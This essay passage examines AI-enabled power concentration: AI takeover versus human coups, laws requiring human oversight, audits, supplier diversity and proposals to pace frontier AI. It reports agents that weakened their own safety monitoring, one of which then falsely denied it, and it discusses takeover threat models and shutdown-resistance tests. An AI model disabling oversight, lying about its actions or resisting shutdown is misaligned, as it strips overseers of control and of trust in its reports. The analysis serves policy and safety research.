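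Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 are the closest to the argument about instrumental goals. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

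An agent might weaken monitoring because the monitoring obstructed its task, as the argument implies, or because it misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Researchers can't tell which from a single incident, but they could repeat the situation many times, with the monitoring blocking the task in half of the trials and not affecting it in the rest. An agent that had misunderstood its permissions should weaken the monitoring about equally often in both cases, while one that treated the monitoring as an obstacle should do so mainly when it blocked the task.

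None of these incidents comes close to a seizure of control. The agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and the disclosures don't describe any agent collecting resources or working towards a goal of its own after the task was over. The companies could still stop the agents and restrict their access. The incidents are some evidence that agents will get around restrictions to finish a task, but almost no evidence that an agent could defeat a determined human response, which the argument also requires.

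The delays are more worrying than the damage, because an agent attempting something more ambitious would be more likely to succeed if its actions went unnoticed or unreported for months.

### Where alignment helps

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare the two kinds of takeover in a post introducing their report, also called *AI-enabled coups*. The two have a similar structure, in which people develop superhuman AI and that AI seizes power. A misaligned AI seizes power for itself, whereas an AI controlled by a small group seizes power for the group.

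Limiting what AI systems can take over would therefore help against both kinds of seizure. An army that kept human soldiers in essential roles would be harder for a president to misuse or for a misaligned model to capture.

Better alignment lowers the risk that an AI system takes control, but it can raise the risk that a small group does. Suppose an AI system has a 30 percent chance of taking control if alignment fails, and a small group has nonplus's 23 percent chance if it succeeds. This example ignores the chance of a human takeover when alignment fails. If alignment has a 50 percent chance of success, the risk is 15 percent from AI and 11.5 percent from people. Raising the chance of success to 90 percent cuts the risk from AI to 3 percent but increases the risk from people to 20.7 percent, so the total falls only from 26.5 to 23.7 percent. Because the 30 percent is invented, only the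 direction of these changes is meaningful.

These risks depend largely on whose intentions the system follows. The example assumes that an aligned system obeys whoever is in control. A system that accepted human correction but refused to help anyone seize power illegally would reduce the risks of both a human coup and an AI takeover. A human coup could also happen if alignment fails. Forethought points out that people might seize power for a while using AI systems that only appeared loyal, then lose it to those systems.

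### Telling them apart

During a takeover, it might be hard to tell whether a small group or an AI system was seizing control. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post, lists this among the objections to distinguishing the two, on the grounds that most scenarios involve both humans and AI systems seeking power. Another objection is that it hardly matters who ends up in charge, because most of the value of the future would be lost either way. Even if that is right, prevention still depends on the distinction, because making a military AI system more obedient would not stop a commander who wants to stage a coup.

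Investigators who found a system with a hidden aim could check whether its behaviour favoured a particular person or company, and whether anyone had arranged for that in training. A hidden loyalty might leave witnesses or records because it starts with a human decision, whereas misalignment can arise without anyone choosing it. Evidence that agents were concealing their actions across many unrelated tasks, with no person benefiting, would suggest misalignment.

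The hardest case would be a leader who followed an AI adviser's plan at every step and believed the plan was their own. The adviser might then have the real authority even though the leader gave all the orders. If the leader ordered the systems to give power back, the systems' response would show whether the leader was in control, but by then it could be too late for anyone else to intervene.

Developers could test for both dangers earlier, in simulations, by checking whether a system lets its principals shut it down in the middle of a task and whether it obeys an illegal order from senior leaders. A system that accepts shutdown but also obeys the illegal order would suit someone planning a coup. One that refuses the order but resists shutdown would pose more of a danger of seizing control itself.

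## Rules and designs meant to keep decisions dispersed

Testing AI systems for obedience to illegal orders would help guard against a coup. But most decisions that have moved to software so far did so because an insurer, an army or a welfare department chose to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such institutions adopt AI slowly and can keep control of it however capable it becomes. If they are right, ordinary laws and checks should have time to work.

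### How fast institutions adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. A better model doesn't make law firms change their habits any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in consequential fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators slow it down.

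Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Early in the year, only 18 percent of US firms used AI in any part of the business. Claude Code users also seemed to give their agents less work than the agents could handle.

Some institutions, however, have adopted new software quickly. The US military had put Claude into its targeting software by late 2024, less than two years after the first Claude model came out, and used that software in a war in 2026. Australia's welfare department expanded its debt checks as much as fiftyfold under Robodebt, with far cruder software. Institutions may move faster when other people suffer the consequences of their mistakes. AI developers can use a new model as soon as they finish training it. Decisions could therefore become concentrated in a few armies, banks and AI companies long before most firms adopt much AI.

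Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people keep control. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, points to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Even if that took 30 years instead of three, executives would end up with formal authority but little real authority. The extra time helps only if people use it to build checks. Kapoor and Narayanan have since suggested that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. This would help because a system that is right 95 percent of the time is much easier to supervise if its mistakes occur in recognisable cases than if they occur at random.

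### Laws that require a person

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe "meaningful human control" as requiring that people understand how a system reaches decisions and can intervene, and that someone is identifiably responsible for the result. The right to operate the system is not enough. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis and the software keeps its answer, the doctor has no control in this sense. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and there is no agreed definition that a legislature could copy into law.

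Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

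Courts have interpreted "solely" by looking at who has real authority over a decision, so Article 22 can apply even when a person nominally approves it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't persuaded that their part had been much more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

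EU law mostly limits automated decisions one complaint at a time. A rejected loan applicant has to suspect that a score decided the outcome and then get evidence of how much weight the bank gave it. The EU Court of Justice made this easier in 2025, when it ruled that companies must explain clearly how they used a person's data in an automated decision. But an applicant who wins may get only a new review by an employee looking at the same score.

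Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit and welfare benefits, to build them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article mentions automation bias by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When software identifies someone from a distance, such as by their face, two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

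These duties cover information and authority, but they set no minimum time per case and don't stop an employer from penalising reviewers who disagree with the system. An employer could train its recruiters well and still give them two seconds per applicant. A court might decide this wasn't effective oversight, but the duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.5 months, it will grow about 24-fold in the 16 months to December 2027. The Act also exempts military systems, so it would not apply to Maven.

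California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, addresses cases like Cigna's. It bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Someone who signed refusals without opening the files would break this rule, so the law addresses nominal approval more directly than the AI Act does. But careful and careless refusals can look the same on paper, and regulators would have to inspect the insurer's records to tell them apart. Federal law largely governs private Medicare plans, so the California law offers little help to patients like those in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

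All three laws specify what a person must do or be able to do, but none requires evidence that this person catches mistakes. A regulator could test this with planted errors and publish the share that each company's reviewers caught.

### Separating builders, users and auditors

Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, worries about a single algorithm that sets the rules for its own operation, applies them, and judges whether the results are acceptable. Mann's remedy is to give these powers to different bodies, as constitutions do. Suppose a biased lending model stays in use only if its developer, the bank that runs it and an outside auditor all fail to stop it. If each independently fails 20 percent of the time, the model stays in use 0.8 percent of the time. But if the bank can't test the model and the auditor sees only what the developer chooses to show, that chance rises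 to 20 percent.

A recent audit fell between these extremes. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected them. Readers learned more than Anthropic alone would have told them, but they couldn't check METR's reasoning.

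Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. This would make the evaluators harder to mislead, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let them send unredacted findings to a regulator, which could keep trade secrets from competitors.

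### Several suppliers that make the same mistakes

A bank could avoid depending on one developer by running two companies' models on every loan application and having staff review the cases where they disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 5 percent of yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 percent of applications, and they disagree on 9.5 percent. But suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60 percent of the time. Then both are wrong on 3 percent of applications, and they disagree on only 4 percent. The comparison now misses twelve times as many mistakes, but staff see fewer disagreements and might conclude that the system is working better.

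A rule that required several suppliers would do little about shared errors unless it also required buyers to test how often the suppliers' models make the same mistakes. Buyers could run these tests on past cases with known outcomes. The best model to pair with a leading one might be less accurate but make different mistakes, and few buyers would choose it on their own.

Having several suppliers protects mainly against problems that affect one company at a time. A bank with a second model already running can quickly drop a developer that raises its prices or changes its policies. The bank might also notice if someone has secretly trained one model to favour certain borrowers, because the other model probably wouldn't favour the same ones.

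### Equally capable AI for courts and opposition parties

Giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties AI as capable as the executive's would help when their problem is understanding what the executive is doing. Suppose a government uses a leading model to draft a 2,000-page bill and publishes it two days before the vote. An opposition party with an equally capable model could find a clause that lets ministers postpone an election, which it might miss if it had a much weaker model or relied on the government's summary.

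An adviser's objection would help much less against a leader who understood it but ignored it. The half-hearted way soldiers and police enforced martial law helped the South Korean parliament defeat it, and no adviser could make a robot army hesitate like that.

The design could also fail if everyone used the same supplier, because that supplier could cut off the opposition or give it slanted advice. The most capable models are often unreleased, so equal access would mean letting judges and legislators use systems that developers consider too dangerous to sell. One compromise is a secure facility where judicial and legislative staff could use such a model, with records that the executive can't read.

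### Appeals that change more than one decision

The right to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision is the oldest of these protections, but it fails when few people use it. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 20,000 of them wrongly. If 0.2 percent of patients appeal, as the plaintiffs against UnitedHealth allege, and nine in ten of them win, the insurer corrects 180 of its 20,000 mistakes, or less than 1 percent.

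An independent doctor who reviewed a random sample of 400 refusals would find about 80 mistakes. This would put the insurer's error rate between roughly 16 and 24 percent, even if no patient had complained. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 200 hours.

When an appeal shows that a method is unlawful, someone must have the power to act on that ruling for everyone affected. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt in 2017 helped only the people who had appealed. An appeal body that could suspend an unlawful method and order the agency to reopen past cases might have stopped the scheme two years earlier. A mistaken ruling by such a body could also do more harm, by halting correct payments or the recovery of valid debts across a whole country.

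### Limiting the capability gap

These checks become harder to operate as AI systems get further ahead of the people checking them. In late 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed slowing or limiting the growth of that gap. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

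Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His proposed "speed limit" would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), which could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

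A fixed wait before a developer can use a new model to help build the next one has more effect when progress is faster. If building each model takes 120 days, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days, which is 1.75 times as long. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 100 days, which is ten times as long. A developer that could build models instantly would be limited to about four generations a year, or 26 with a 14-day wait. These figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. But unlike a delayed release, the wait restricts what developers do with their best models in private, where a developer could build a lead without outsiders noticing.

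On November 30, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

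The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text and which Pachocki had used a week earlier to chart OpenAI's progress. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because companies could game it easily. A developer could stop just short of the limit, put its remaining computing power into the later training that perplexity doesn't measure, and get a far more capable model at the same perplexity. The limit would then push companies towards more training by trial and error, which could reward a system for undermining human control.

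Any limit on how intelligent models may be would also leave most of the capability gap in place, since a model no better than a good loan officer could still read every application in the country at almost no cost. Any such limit would have allowed PxDx and the Robodebt software.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to protect their position and keep out competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) criticized the September essay, objecting that Anthropic wanted to help set the pace of a race it was winning.

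Fixed costs give the charge some force. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $200 million a year, they would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 40 percent at one that earns $500 million. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay, which suggests that Amodei's plan didn't worry investors. But the shares had fallen the week before, and one morning's trading is very weak evidence about who would benefit from a law.

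The speed limit could have the opposite effect from the audits. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law copied that condition, a company six months behind wouldn't have to wait, so it could catch up while the leader waited. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial, given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

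*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Liability costs a newcomer nothing until its product hurts someone, and it requires no regulator whom the leading companies could influence. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), replies that companies should face both. Complying with the new law would not protect a company from lawsuits, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the reverse. But this reply doesn't reduce the cost of compliance or address the worry that a president who can block any company's training run could use that power to make AI companies cooperate. Requiring a court to confirm each order quickly would make the power harder to abuse.

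### What it costs to keep people deciding

Bail decisions offer unusually good evidence of what people lose when a human decides worse than a machine. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss their court dates. In their simulations, the algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed court dates. In a similar city where judges jail 10,000 people a year before trial, leaving the decision to judges could mean jailing up to about 4,200 of them without improving court attendance.

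The real figure may be lower. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, though the researchers partly addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges with similar caseloads. Judges may also care about things the algorithm wasn't trained to predict, such as whether a defendant has children at home. Judges in Kentucky didn't always follow the scores they were given, so a city might have to take the decision away from judges to get the full benefit.

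A city that let one algorithm make every bail decision would effectively have a single decider. A bad update could jail thousands of people before anyone noticed, and after some years few judges might have the practice to take over.

A city could preserve much of the protection by letting judges decide a random 5 percent of cases without seeing the algorithm's score. Those cases would keep some judges in practice and show whether the algorithm was still doing better than they were. By the same arithmetic, about 210 people a year would be jailed unnecessarily instead of 4,200. Each of them could fairly object that the city had randomly chosen them for a worse decision, and a court might agree.
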